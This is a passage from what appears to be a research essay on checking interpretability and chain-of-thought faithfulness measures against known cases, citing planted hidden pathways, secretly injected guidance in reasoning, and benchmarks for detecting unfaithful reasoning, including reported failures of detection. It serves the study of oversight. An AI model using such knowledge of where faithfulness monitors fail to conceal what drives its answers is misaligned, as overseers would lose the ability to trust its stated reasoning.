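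No published study seems to have measured these error rates for the use of predicted reactions. Liu and Chen did something similar for patching by planting hidden pathways in networks. Researchers who study written reasoning have also begun to check their measures against known cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models when it was already clear which one's reasoning should count as more faithful. The models differed significantly on every measure, but one measure ranked them in the wrong order. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) secretly adds guidance to a model's reasoning and checks whether the unfaithfulness score rises as it should.

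Human labels are a weaker standard. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tests eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning on more than 1,000 expert-labelled pieces of reasoning, but the experts also had to infer from the text what had influenced the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that detection based on such measures fails on questions the models get wrong.

Programs that write out their prediction can calibrate tests that work on prompts and replies. They are less useful for calibrating probes, steering and ablation, because the surrounding code chooses the reply rather than the network. For those methods, researchers could train one small network to imitate the forecasting program and another to imitate the rule program, using enough unusual listeners that neither network could succeed with the other's method. Even then, the error rates might not apply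 to a large chat model, which could combine a habit and a prediction in the same reply.
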